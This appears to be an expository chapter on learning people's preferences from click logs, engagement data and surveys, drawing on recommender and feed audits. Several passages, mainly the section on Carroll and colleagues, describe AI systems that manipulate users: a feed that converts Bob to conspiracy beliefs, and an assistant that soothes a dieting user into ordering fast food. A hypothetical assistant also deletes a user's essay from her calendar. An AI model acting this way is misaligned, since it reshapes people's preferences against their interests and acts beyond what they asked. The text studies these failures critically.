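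The agents were also easy to steer. On six of the 14 tasks, the researchers added badges for discounts, bestsellers and popular choices. With instructions that included a value, an agent based on GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps on tasks with badges and 5.9 on those without. Two other agents showed similar drops, and the fourth showed a smaller one that could have been due to chance. Differences between the two sets of tasks may explain part of this, although the effect remained when the researchers controlled for the type of task.

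Agents told to be frugal when buying headphones consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge were cheaper. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents may behave differently. An observer would still need to know which clicks came from an agent. Ana's instruction to the agent is better evidence of her preferences than the clicks that followed, because she wrote it herself. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that explicit preferences steered the agents towards matching choices, so a request for vegan food would appear in the instruction and usually in the result.

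### Moving the item, changing the default and asking

Someone who controls the page can test whether position explains a difference in clicks by swapping the items. In the example of the two articles, the two-part model predicts these results:

| Article | Clicks in first place | Clicks in fifth place |
|---|---|---|
| The one that started first | 30% | 6% |
| The one that started fifth | 45% | 9% |

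Each article gets a fifth as many clicks in fifth place as in first, so we can infer from the swap that people notice fifth place a fifth as often. If the two articles had lost very different shares of their clicks in fifth place, a model that applies the same reduction to every article would be too simple. If both had kept their old click rates after the swap, position would have made no difference, and the article that started in first place really would be more popular.

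Old logs sometimes contain items that appeared in several positions, but deliberately swapping items gives better evidence of how position affects clicks. A recommender usually moves an item up because it predicts more clicks, so the items in first place may differ from the rest in appeal as well as position. Showing items in random order avoids this problem.

A website can test a choice such as the cookie banner by making both options equally easy and seeing whether people still choose the same one. If Ana refuses when refusing takes one click, she accepted 40 times mostly because accepting was easier. If she still accepts, she may not mind tracking, or she may be clicking by habit. Putting "refuse" where "accept" used to be would help distinguish the two, because a person acting by habit would probably click the old spot. A website that tried this would have to let her undo the choice.

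The observer can't learn what Ana believed by changing the page, so they have to ask her. Useful questions are about facts, such as "Did you think there were tickets left?", "Did you know you could refuse?" or "Were you trying to change what the app shows you?" The best time to ask is soon after the click, before she forgets, and the best first question is "Was that you?"

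## Choices people regret, and tastes that change

Someone can notice every option on a page, know what each one is and do all her own clicking, and still regret her choice. Ana's log contains 30 hours of short videos. If she kept meaning to stop after ten minutes, her clicks are good evidence of what she wanted for the next half-minute but poor evidence of how she wanted to spend the evening. The videos may also have changed her tastes during the four weeks, in which case no single set of preferences describes the whole log.

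### Two selves and one feed

This simplified example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much what people view can differ from what they value. After each item in a feed, a person continues to the next with a fixed probability c, so she sees 1/(1 − c) items on average.

| Feed | Value of each item to her | Chance of going on | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | 0.5 | 2 | +2 |
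| Second | −0.1 | 0.95 | 20 | −2 |

A company that compared the feeds by items viewed would score the second feed ten times higher, even though every visit to it leaves the person worse off.

The illustration doesn't explain why anyone would keep looking at items she would rather not see, or why she would open such a feed at all. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains both with a model in which two selves share control of one person.

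The reflective self gets an average value v̄ from each item while she is still interested. After each item, her interest continues with probability q. Once it ends, further items are worth nothing to her. Each item also takes time she could have spent on something else, which would have given her value W.

The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides, and the person leaves if she has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content because it resembles the pull of a bowl of potato chips. The reflective self knows about this weakness and allows for it when deciding whether to open the app.

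A visit therefore has two parts. She wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v̄ − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs her W. Adding the two parts gives

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of the visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second sum is negative, she doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish, when W is 1, v̄ is 2 and q is 0.8.

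| Moreishness (p) | Items she wants | Extra items | Items viewed | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | She stays away | – | 0 | 0 |

If a company kept making its content more moreish, visits would double in length and then stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to some of the heaviest users suddenly deleting their accounts. They prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises viewing always gives the user a net value of zero.

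The company could also have doubled the length of her visits by making the content interesting for longer. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, she again views ten items, but the visit is now worth 10 to her. In both cases her visits grow from five items to ten, so the company can't tell from their length whether she gained 5 or lost 5.

### When more viewing is good for the viewer

Moreish content can be good for people, up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a case in which more tempting items are also more valuable. If v̄ is 2 + p and the other numbers stay the same, the user does best when p is about 0.55. She then views 6.2 items and gains 6.5, compared with the 5 she gains when nothing tempts her. As p rises further, she views more items but her gain falls. A company that maximised viewing would push p up to about 0.9, where she views 14.5 items and gains nothing.

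Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable for only two reasons: the engaging content may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less from each item. The second can occur even in someone with no impulsive self. For example, if a repair video is worth 5 to Ana and the time she spends watching it is worth 1, she gains 4. A ten-part series worth 1.2 per part, with each part taking as long as that video, gains her only 2 in total but produces ten times the viewing.

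If nothing on a platform is very moreish and all its items have similar value, the content that maximises engagement is close to the best content for users. A knitting tutorial site may well meet both conditions. Anyone who uses engagement to measure value is assuming that both conditions hold, and should explain why they do.

The layout affects moreishness too. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to a page that offers several options at once, where the user takes the first one that tempts her. If each option has a 20% chance of tempting her, the chance that at least one does is 49% with three options and 89% with ten. With more options, her reflective self has better ones to choose from but gets to choose less often. The number of options that maximises viewing therefore tends to be larger than the number best for the user, although the researchers found an example of the reverse.

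The model shows that users can spend a long time on a platform and get little value from it, even when the platform sincerely wants them to be happy. It was not fitted to anyone's behaviour, and it does not estimate how often this happens.

### A task left until the last day

People also neglect things they care about, which misleads an observer in the opposite direction. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, which is tedious, or relax. If she works, she later gets a reward, minus a tiny amount for each day she delayed. A perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, but Alice writes it on the ninth.

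Economists explain this kind of delay with hyperbolic discounting, in which people give much more weight to today than to tomorrow but see little difference between two distant days. A reward might count for half its full value if it is a day away, a third if it is two days away and a quarter if it is three days away, and effort is discounted in the same way. In Alice's case, suppose the effort of writing is 1 and the reward is 3.5, and the reward arrives two days after she does the work.

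- Working today is worth −1 + 3.5/3, or about 0.17.
- Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 3.5/4, or about 0.38.

Every morning until the last, working tomorrow seems better to her than working today, and she believes she will do it. On the last day she can't delay any longer, and she works because the 0.17 she gets from working is better than nothing. Throughout, she values the paper at three and a half times the effort.

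Steinhardt and Evans applied two models to Alice's nine days. The first made the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, that she chooses the best option apart from random mistakes. After six days of waiting, it wrongly indicated with near certainty that the paper was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the last day, its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as a series of nearly random choices.

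The second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting without assuming it, never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. Steinhardt and Evans note that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the models. They tested only this one invented case, but situations like it are common. For example, if Ana left a nursing essay unopened for six days, an assistant that used the first model might remove it from her calendar to make room for videos.

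### Evidence from Twitter and X

Kleinberg and colleagues mention experiments in which people who stopped using social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. We would expect this if much of their use had little value to them, but we can't tell from these results which of their choices were mistakes.

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter by comparing engagement with what people wanted, tweet by tweet. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

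Users rated tweets from the engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets from the chronological set (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological set's political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so more time on the site did not mean that people preferred the political tweets they were shown.

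Tweets from the engagement ranking also made readers angrier by 0.27 standard deviations and happier by 0.12. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that a company tests its rankings to keep people coming back. Strong feelings of either kind may be enough to hold someone's attention.

These results fit the two-selves model but don't prove it. The researchers asked people what they wanted to see, not whether they regretted what they had read. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also had to consider every tweet one at a time, whereas normally they could have scrolled past most of them.

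A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some kinds of engagement fit people's values much better than others. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They asked participants how important 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, were to them, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. They then correlated each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in different parts of their feed. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other.

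People's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they had chosen to follow, but at −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts. That second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what users did with the posts.

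| Values in posts that users | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then promotes more such posts. They say that only an experiment could confirm this. The evidence on replies is also thin, since they made up 6.8% of the 961 actions recorded from 149 people.

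Ana might spend twenty minutes on a careful reply to a post she thinks is cruel, and be glad afterwards that she did. She has acted on her considered preferences, and it would be a mistake to treat her reply as a request for more cruel posts. Some of the gap between engagement and values therefore comes from a bad model of how choices reflect preferences, and has little to do with weak self-control.

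### Whether the reflective self should decide

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, and they present this as a choice of perspective. Their formula gives no value to the impulsive self's enjoyment, so the ten-item visit with p at 0.833 has a value of 0, because the five extra items subtract 5 from its value and add nothing. If the fun of each extra item counted for 1, the same visit would be worth 5. We couldn't determine from any log which value is right, because the behaviour is the same in both cases.

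Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and cite research in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones. They argue that equating someone's real preferences with those she would have after quiet reflection relies on a meta-preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences. Ana may have a different meta-preference, because she may think that she plans her life too cautiously and makes her best decisions at midnight.

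People may also report regret they don't feel. They know they are supposed to feel bad about watching silly videos, so they may tell a researcher that they do, and then happily watch more. This is one reason economists have usually trusted what people choose over what they report.

The Twitter audit provides some evidence that people's answers are not only an attempt to sound respectable. Milli and colleagues selected the ten tweets each user most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that the user had rated. These contained less hostility towards the user's own political side than the engagement ranking did, but about as much towards the other side. People who were trying to sound respectable would presumably have objected to both.

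The same finding weakens the assumption that reflection makes people fairer. That assumption held for ethnic groups in *Automating Automaticity*, Agan and co-workers' audit of Facebook. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for politics, where users' deliberate answers favoured their own side more than the engagement ranking did. They suggest that political loyalty may be partly a considered preference. However, they had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement ranking had selected half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side.

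The objection is right that calm reflection has no automatic authority, but neither does the impulse behind a click. Franklin and colleagues leave the decision to the person's meta-preferences, but caution that a weak one shouldn't override a strong ordinary preference. Ana's meta-preference is weak if she mentions only once, when asked, that she probably watches too much. But if she complains about it unprompted for months and sets a timer on her phone, it would be disrespectful to insist that her viewing shows what she really wants.

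### Tastes that the feed itself alters

The two-selves model assumes that a person stays the same from one visit to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues consider this a limitation, and cite *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, as suggesting that habit may play a major role in overuse. If watching tonight makes Ana keener to watch tomorrow, the log partly records how her preferences formed.

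Franklin and colleagues describe a loop in which preferences and behaviour shape each other. Often the behaviour comes first. Ana may at first open celebrity gossip only because the app puts it at the top of the screen, then get to know the celebrities and begin to care what happens to them. An observer who corrected each click for the layout's influence would still find a real taste for gossip in her later clicks, because the layout had helped to create that taste.

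If Ana's log covered six months, it might include 100 choices between a documentary and gossip in the first month and another 100 in the last, with both options equally prominent.

| Period | Documentary chosen | Preference for the documentary (logistic formula, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 80 of 100 | 1.39 |
| Last month | 30 of 100 | −0.85 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 0.20 |

Ana's combined log from a month in spring and a month in autumn suggests a slight preference for documentaries, which she had in neither month. A similar result can occur when two flatmates with different tastes share an account.

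Her choices could also have changed while her tastes stayed the same. She may have seen all the good documentaries, begun using the app when she was tired, or discovered that she had liked gossip all along. If the app stopped offering the documentaries she used to like, she would also be choosing from a different selection.

It is uncertain how much feeds change people. In a large study cited by Milli and colleagues, Guess and co-workers changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts and found no significant effect on users' hostility to the other political side over periods of up to three months. That study concerned political feeling, and tastes in entertainment may be easier to shift. It also couldn't detect slower effects, such as writers learning to produce whatever ranks well.

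When a feed's ranking affects people slowly, it is hard to find a record of their preferences that it hasn't affected to use for comparison. Milli and colleagues used the accounts that someone follows as their baseline because these look like deliberate choices. But people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so over the years the ranking shapes that list too.

### Choosing between the old tastes and the new

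*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The second request may be a lapse, or she may have changed her mind, and the log entry is the same either way. The assistant may even have caused the change, if its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction and soothing her worries was easier than keeping her on a healthy diet.

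Carroll and colleagues model such cases by replacing the single reward function with a family of them. The one a person has at a given moment depends on their mental state, which a machine's actions can change. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his original state, he scores this at −100 each time. After seeing them, he becomes a believer and scores it at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the scores for three days of conspiracy theories are:

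| Tastes used for scoring | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those he has at the time | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| His original ones | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| His final ones | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over a long period uses the first row, since each click reflects the person's tastes at the time. The best policy by that measure is to convert Bob, even though he objects at the start. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that a machine that plans far enough ahead will permanently change someone's tastes if it can, and if the changed person would give higher scores on average than the original person ever could.

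Making a system plan only a short way ahead doesn't reliably prevent unwanted influence. It rules out influence that works slowly or is rewarded only later, but some kinds are rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks right away but later makes people trust the site less. A system that plans only for the next click would choose it every time, while one that plans further ahead would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying systems that plan further ahead.

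Scoring everything by the person's original tastes can also go wrong, even though it seems to remove the machine's reason for changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If he became one, he would come to hate the life. A machine that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although from then on he would score every day at −10. Similarly, if Bob was already a believer when the machine learned his tastes, it would keep him one, and would even convert him back if he began to doubt. Collecting fresh data wouldn't help, because Bob would say he was happy as a believer.

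Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all and find a fault in each.

| Whose tastes count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | It pays even more, since her earlier objections don't count |
| Those she had at the start | She can't develop, or she ends up miserable like Derek |
| Those she would have developed without the machine | It gives up on helping her tastes improve, and can still push her into a life like Derek's |
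| Those she has at each moment, if the machine leaves their development unchanged | Often the machine may do nothing at all |
| Those she has now, with no thought for later | Clickbait, and a less capable machine |
| One set that someone has declared to be correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change her |
| All those she could come to have, each of which must do at least as well as without the machine | Often the machine may do nothing at all |

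The last rule, one of the researchers' own proposals, does allow actions that every version of the person would welcome. Ana's view of gossip may change between spring and autumn, but she would like a reminder about her exam in either season.

Carroll and colleagues argue that influence can seem welcome even when it produces the same scores as Bob's, which challenges the intuition that his original tastes are obviously the ones to respect. For instance, a friend might drag Ana to an opera that she hates, after which she loves opera for the rest of her life. Her scores would be −100, +100, +100, the same as Bob's. Someone who approves of the friend but disapproves of the conspiracy feed must be relying on something outside the scores.

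Part of what clicks miss may be how a person's tastes changed. Franklin and colleagues argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form. They may welcome a taste they acquired by learning or by deliberately working on their character, but object to the same taste if it came from a technique they never noticed. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can't express such preferences directly. A log of clicks can hardly do so either, since it doesn't record how someone came to like something.

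The paper's examples are all small and invented, and they show only that each rule can fail. Carroll and colleagues also assume that we can say what would have happened without the machine, which is often difficult. But even when they assume that we know every version of the person's preferences perfectly, they find no rule that works everywhere. More data can't solve this problem, because it concerns which preferences to serve once we know them all. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose tastes are changing without a general theory of how to do it.

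### Comparing quick with slow choices, and early with late ones

Anyone who has a log of people's choices should divide it by how much thought each choice probably took, and also by date, with at least one early period and one late one. Letting the next video play, or opening whatever comes up in the feed, takes almost no thought. Searching for something by name, saving it for later or following an account usually takes more.

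Both comparisons should cover choices between the same kinds of item in similar positions on the page. The patterns in Ana's choices between documentaries and gossip might mean the following.

| Pattern in the log | Likely explanation | How to treat the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and slow choices agree, and neither changes | No sign of conflict or changing tastes | Use the clicks, for choices of this kind |
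| Quick choices favour gossip and slow ones documentaries throughout | Her impulses and her plans disagree | Record two preferences and don't average them |
| Only the quick choices move towards gossip | The feed has become more moreish, or she has formed a habit | Treat the late quick choices with suspicion |
| Both move towards gossip | Her tastes have changed, or she has learned what she likes | Put a date on each preference and find out what else changed |

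The speed of a choice is only a rough sign of how much thought went into it. Ana may instantly choose a song she has loved for years, and a long pause before a click may mean that the page confused her or that someone came to the door. Anyone who controls the page can get better evidence by adding a short break to the feed. Kleinberg and colleagues expect a break to have little effect on people who are still interested, while those who are there only on impulse will tend to leave. If many people leave, the content before the break was probably moreish. Autoplay provides the opposite test because it removes the pause between videos. If turning it on raises the viewing of gossip much more than that of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

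When something has a deadline, the log should extend past that deadline before anyone concludes that the person doesn't care about it. The choice model should also allow for procrastination.

To find out whether the feed caused a change in taste, we also need to know how the person's tastes would have developed without it. The best available estimate usually comes from a group of similar people whose feed stayed the same, ideally because the company picked them at random. If their slow choices moved towards gossip as much as Ana's did, something other than the feed probably caused the change.

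## Asking people what they want

Ana could fill many of the gaps in her log in one conversation. She could say that she sings in a choir, wants to be a nurse and would like the river cleaned. It is less clear whether asking helps when a company already has plenty of data, for example about which films someone will enjoy.

### Two theories about what a person can add

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes two opposing theories about whether asking people about their taste adds anything to records of their choices. According to the crowd view, records of Ana's and other people's past choices already contain anything useful she could say about her taste. In one study, a recommender was better than friends and family at predicting which jokes a person would find funny. People can also misjudge their own enjoyment. Gilbert and co-workers found that people predicted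 their reaction to an event more accurately when they knew only how a stranger had reacted than when they knew about the event itself.

The other theory comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that much economically important knowledge is scattered among individuals, and that no central authority can collect it all. Ana may know that a film's trailer didn't interest her, or that a friend with similar taste loved the film. A company learns these things only if she tells it.

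Chen and colleagues split a person's rating of a film into four parts:

rating = q + μ + τ + ε

Here q is the film's general appeal, μ is how generous the person is with stars, τ is how well this film suits this person, and ε is chance, such as her mood that evening. A recommender can estimate q from everyone's ratings and μ from hers, but nobody can predict ε. The theories differ on τ. On the crowd view, a recommender can learn from past ratings nearly everything about τ that anyone could know in advance, while on Hayek's view the person knows something about τ that isn't in the ratings.

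### Forecasts about films

Chen and colleagues tested the theories with data from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site run by a university research lab. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage whether they had seen a particular film. Members who hadn't could say how they expected to rate it, from half a star to five stars, and how sure they were.

Members made 26,020 of these forecasts. In 551 cases, from 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later. Chen and colleagues left out quicker ratings because most came within half an hour of the forecast, too soon to have watched the film.

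They compared the forecasts with the site's own predictions and with three recommenders they built using up to 33 million ratings. One recommender looked for hidden patterns of taste, another used the member's ratings of similar films, and the third combined both methods with the other available information.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
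|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined recommender | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Ratings of similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Hidden patterns of taste | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| The film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

The members were the best predictors of their own ratings. Adding their forecasts to the combined recommender's existing inputs cut its average squared error by 26%, with a plausible range of about 13% to 39%.

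Much of what members' forecasts added concerned the part of a rating that the film's and the member's average ratings don't predict. The forecasts correlated 0.63 with that part, compared with at most 0.47 for the recommenders. A member's earlier forecasts about other films couldn't replace their forecast for the current film, so the extra knowledge seems to be about the particular film.

The crowd view did better at ordering films. The last column of the table shows how often two films that a member later rated differently were put in the right order. The members' lead over the three trained recommenders could be due to chance, since only 77 members had such pairs. When at least 90 days passed before the rating, the recommenders ordered the films better than the members did, but that comparison includes only 27 members. A company that only needs to decide which films to show first may therefore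 gain little by asking members.

One objection is that someone who has forecast four stars may later give four stars to be consistent. Chen and colleagues checked this with 238 forecasts about films that members said they hadn't seen but had rated, typically about four years earlier. The forecasts couldn't have influenced these old ratings, and the two correlated 0.67, though some members may have half remembered their opinions. The recommenders predicted the ratings at least as well as the members did, but they had plenty of data, since the films were mostly old and popular and the members had rated a great many others. Asking seems to help most when recommenders have little data.

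### The forecasts nobody could check

Members ignored 98.8% of the 3 million prompts, and only about 2% of the forecasts led to a rating that Chen and colleagues could use. People mostly watch films they expect to like, so those forecasts weren't typical. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one. We therefore know little about how accurate people are when they expect to dislike something.

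Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of forecast that rarely led to a rating. After this correction, the correlation for reasonably well-known films was 0.75 for the members and 0.54 for the best recommender. The correction assumes that, among similar forecasts, whether someone rated a film did not depend on how much they liked it. But a person who hates a film may turn it off after ten minutes and never rate it.

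The study also didn't compare asking people with recording their clicks. Its recommenders learned from star ratings, which are already answers to a question. A click log lacks those answers, so a forecast might add more to it than to the ratings, but nobody can calculate how much more from these results.

### Enjoyment and time well spent

The wording of a question can determine which preference the answer describes. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to.

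The researchers trained models to predict both answers and used them to recommend one article to each new participant. The main comparison covers the 2,504 of 6,488 participants for whom the two models picked different articles. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to pick personal finance tips, for example, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to pick a paternity scandal.

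| Result | Article chosen by actual preference | Article chosen by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

A satisfaction survey that asked about enjoyment would favour the first set of articles, and one that asked about time well spent would favour the second. A company therefore has to decide which preference it wants to serve before it runs a survey. For Ana's 30 hours of videos, the question about time well spent is closer to her considered preference.

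The experiment is only modest evidence that people were better off. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, and they judged it immediately afterwards. Nobody paid for the service. People may also have given respectable rather than sincere answers both about what they would ideally read and about whether their time was well spent, which could make the two sets of answers agree.

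But serving people's ideal preferences may mean giving up little on their actual ones. When the researchers simulated recommendations for people in the first study whose two articles differed, the article chosen for ideal preference scored about 15 points higher out of 100 on ideal preference than the other article, and only 4 points lower on actual preference.

### Sliders for values

Ana can't answer a question about every post in her feed, but she could state general principles for a computer to apply. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built sliders for 19 values, such as caring, tradition and pleasure. A person gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a language model rates from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expresses that value. The post's score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the person's weight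 for that value.

Suppose Ana sets caring to 1, pleasure to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post about neighbours shopping for a sick man might rate 5 for caring and 1 for pleasure, giving it a score of 4.5. A funny video that rates 6 for pleasure and 0 for caring would score −3 and drop down the feed.

The researchers took posts from participants' own Twitter/X feeds and tested whether participants could tell a feed ranked by values from the ordinary one. When a feed was ranked by one value they had rated highly in a questionnaire, the 141 participants identified it 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised the result 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more. People who can't recognise the effect of their settings will have trouble correcting them.

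Among the 47 people who could change every slider, slider settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with questionnaire answers about the same values. People may have been sincere in both, since someone could value tradition in their own life without wanting to see posts about it.

The new rankings were almost unrelated to the usual ones. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. But sorting posts by length might also produce an unrelated order. The experiments also measured whether people recognised their feeds and how hard the sliders were to use, not whether people preferred the new feeds.

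### Correcting a list of interests

A company can also show people what it has inferred about them and let them correct it. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does this at Meta, where they work. The system writes a list of a person's interests based on their Instagram or Facebook activity, and the person can add or remove entries.

When 393 users reviewed the displayed interests, they judged about 88.5% accurate. Of the entries they rejected, 41% came from things they had viewed but weren't interested in, and 29% were passing interests. A person can correct these mistakes in seconds, but more viewing data might only reinforce them.

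An accurate list can still be incomplete, so Ana would still have to add singing herself. In a separate test, the first ten interests the model proposed covered an average of 29% of those on lists that users had checked and added to. The figure is low partly because ten entries can't cover a long list.

Adding an interest changed what people saw. The average user received a matching video on the same day for about 80% of newly added interests. In an experiment on Instagram, switching off the features that act on these additions reduced the rate of same-day matches by 33.5 percentage points.

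People liked 11.55% of the videos that matched interests they had declared, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations, but they watched the matching videos for 10% less time. Likes would therefore suggest that people were right about their interests, and time spent that they were wrong. The two sets of videos may have differed in length and in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish whether people were right.

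A control can also feel useful without doing anything. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) cites research suggesting that fake controls can make users more satisfied, and that people may not notice even large effects of real ones. A company should therefore measure what a control changes on the screen, as well as ask whether people like having it. Stray and colleagues also ask what a platform should do if someone with an eating disorder requests dieting videos. The request is a stated preference, but it may not be what the person would want on reflection.

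### Asking again after the result

People sometimes change their answers after acting on what they were shown. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's response straight away. The extension asks again if a related email later suggests that they may have acted on the response.

Eight people used it for two weeks and gave both ratings for 71 conversations, typically about two days apart. Their trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

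These results are exploratory. Of five qualities, only trust showed a statistically significant overall change, and it was barely significant. Asking people whether they would now rate an answer differently may itself encourage them to change their rating. The study also had no comparison group of people who rated the answers again without having acted on the advice.

Asking people is a good way to learn their preferences about things that benefit them later. If Ana rates a nursing video as dull on Monday and useful after Friday's exam, an observer should keep both answers, because a video can be both dull and useful.

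### Putting a price on a cleaner river

Surveys are often the only way to learn what people want for shared conditions such as the river. A researcher can use the referendum format that Arrow and colleagues recommended and ask about several prices, with a separate random group of residents for each, so that nobody's answer to one price affects her answer to the next. The results for Ana's town might be:

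| Levy per resident | Would vote yes |
|---|---|
| $10 | 80% |
| $50 | 55% |
| $200 | 25% |

From these answers, 25% of residents value a clean river at $200 or more, another 30% at $50 or more, and another 25% at $10 or more. Counting everyone at the lowest value consistent with the answers, and the remaining 20% at zero, the average is at least

0.25 × 200 + 0.30 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = $67.50

The clean-up costs $10 per resident, so it seems well worth doing. Some people who say yes in a survey would vote no if they had to pay. But the average amount people are willing to pay would fall below $10 only if about 85% of the yes answers at every price were false. The survey can therefore support the decision even if nobody trusts the exact figure.

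Residents may also say yes to show that they support the environment, whatever the project. Researchers can check for this by asking another group about cleaning twice as much of the river. If that group would pay no more than the first, the answers are probably a better measure of general approval than of the value of this clean-up.

The same kind of question works for a social media platform. Given Bursztyn and colleagues' results, the question should state whether other people would leave too, and whether leaving would be permanent or last a month.

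### Forecasting one's own feelings

Many of these questions ask people to predict how they will feel. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) studied such predictions in 209 adults over a week. Each evening, participants predicted their feelings for the next day on a scale from 0 to 100, then reported their actual feelings up to nine times during that day.

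On average, people overestimated their positive feelings by only about 3 points. They were worse at predicting how much one day would differ from another. When someone forecast positive feelings 10 points above her usual level, she felt about 2.6 points above it. So if Ana expects to enjoy Saturday more than Friday, she is probably right, but the difference is likely to be smaller than she expects.

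It isn't always clear whether a forecast of feelings should match what people feel at the time or what they remember later. Participants' forecasts of negative feelings averaged 29.5, almost the same as their recollections each evening, but their reports during the day averaged 23.7. Someone who expects a bad day may correctly predict how she will remember it but overestimate how bad she will feel during most of it.

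*Using emotion to guide decisions* gives two reasons why people overestimate how much an event will affect them. They imagine the central part of the event, such as a sunset on the beach, and forget the sunburn. They also underestimate how quickly they will get used to things. But they predict how strongly they will feel about an event more accurately than how they will feel in general. So it would be better to ask Ana how much she will enjoy Thursday's choir practice than how much happier the choir will make her.

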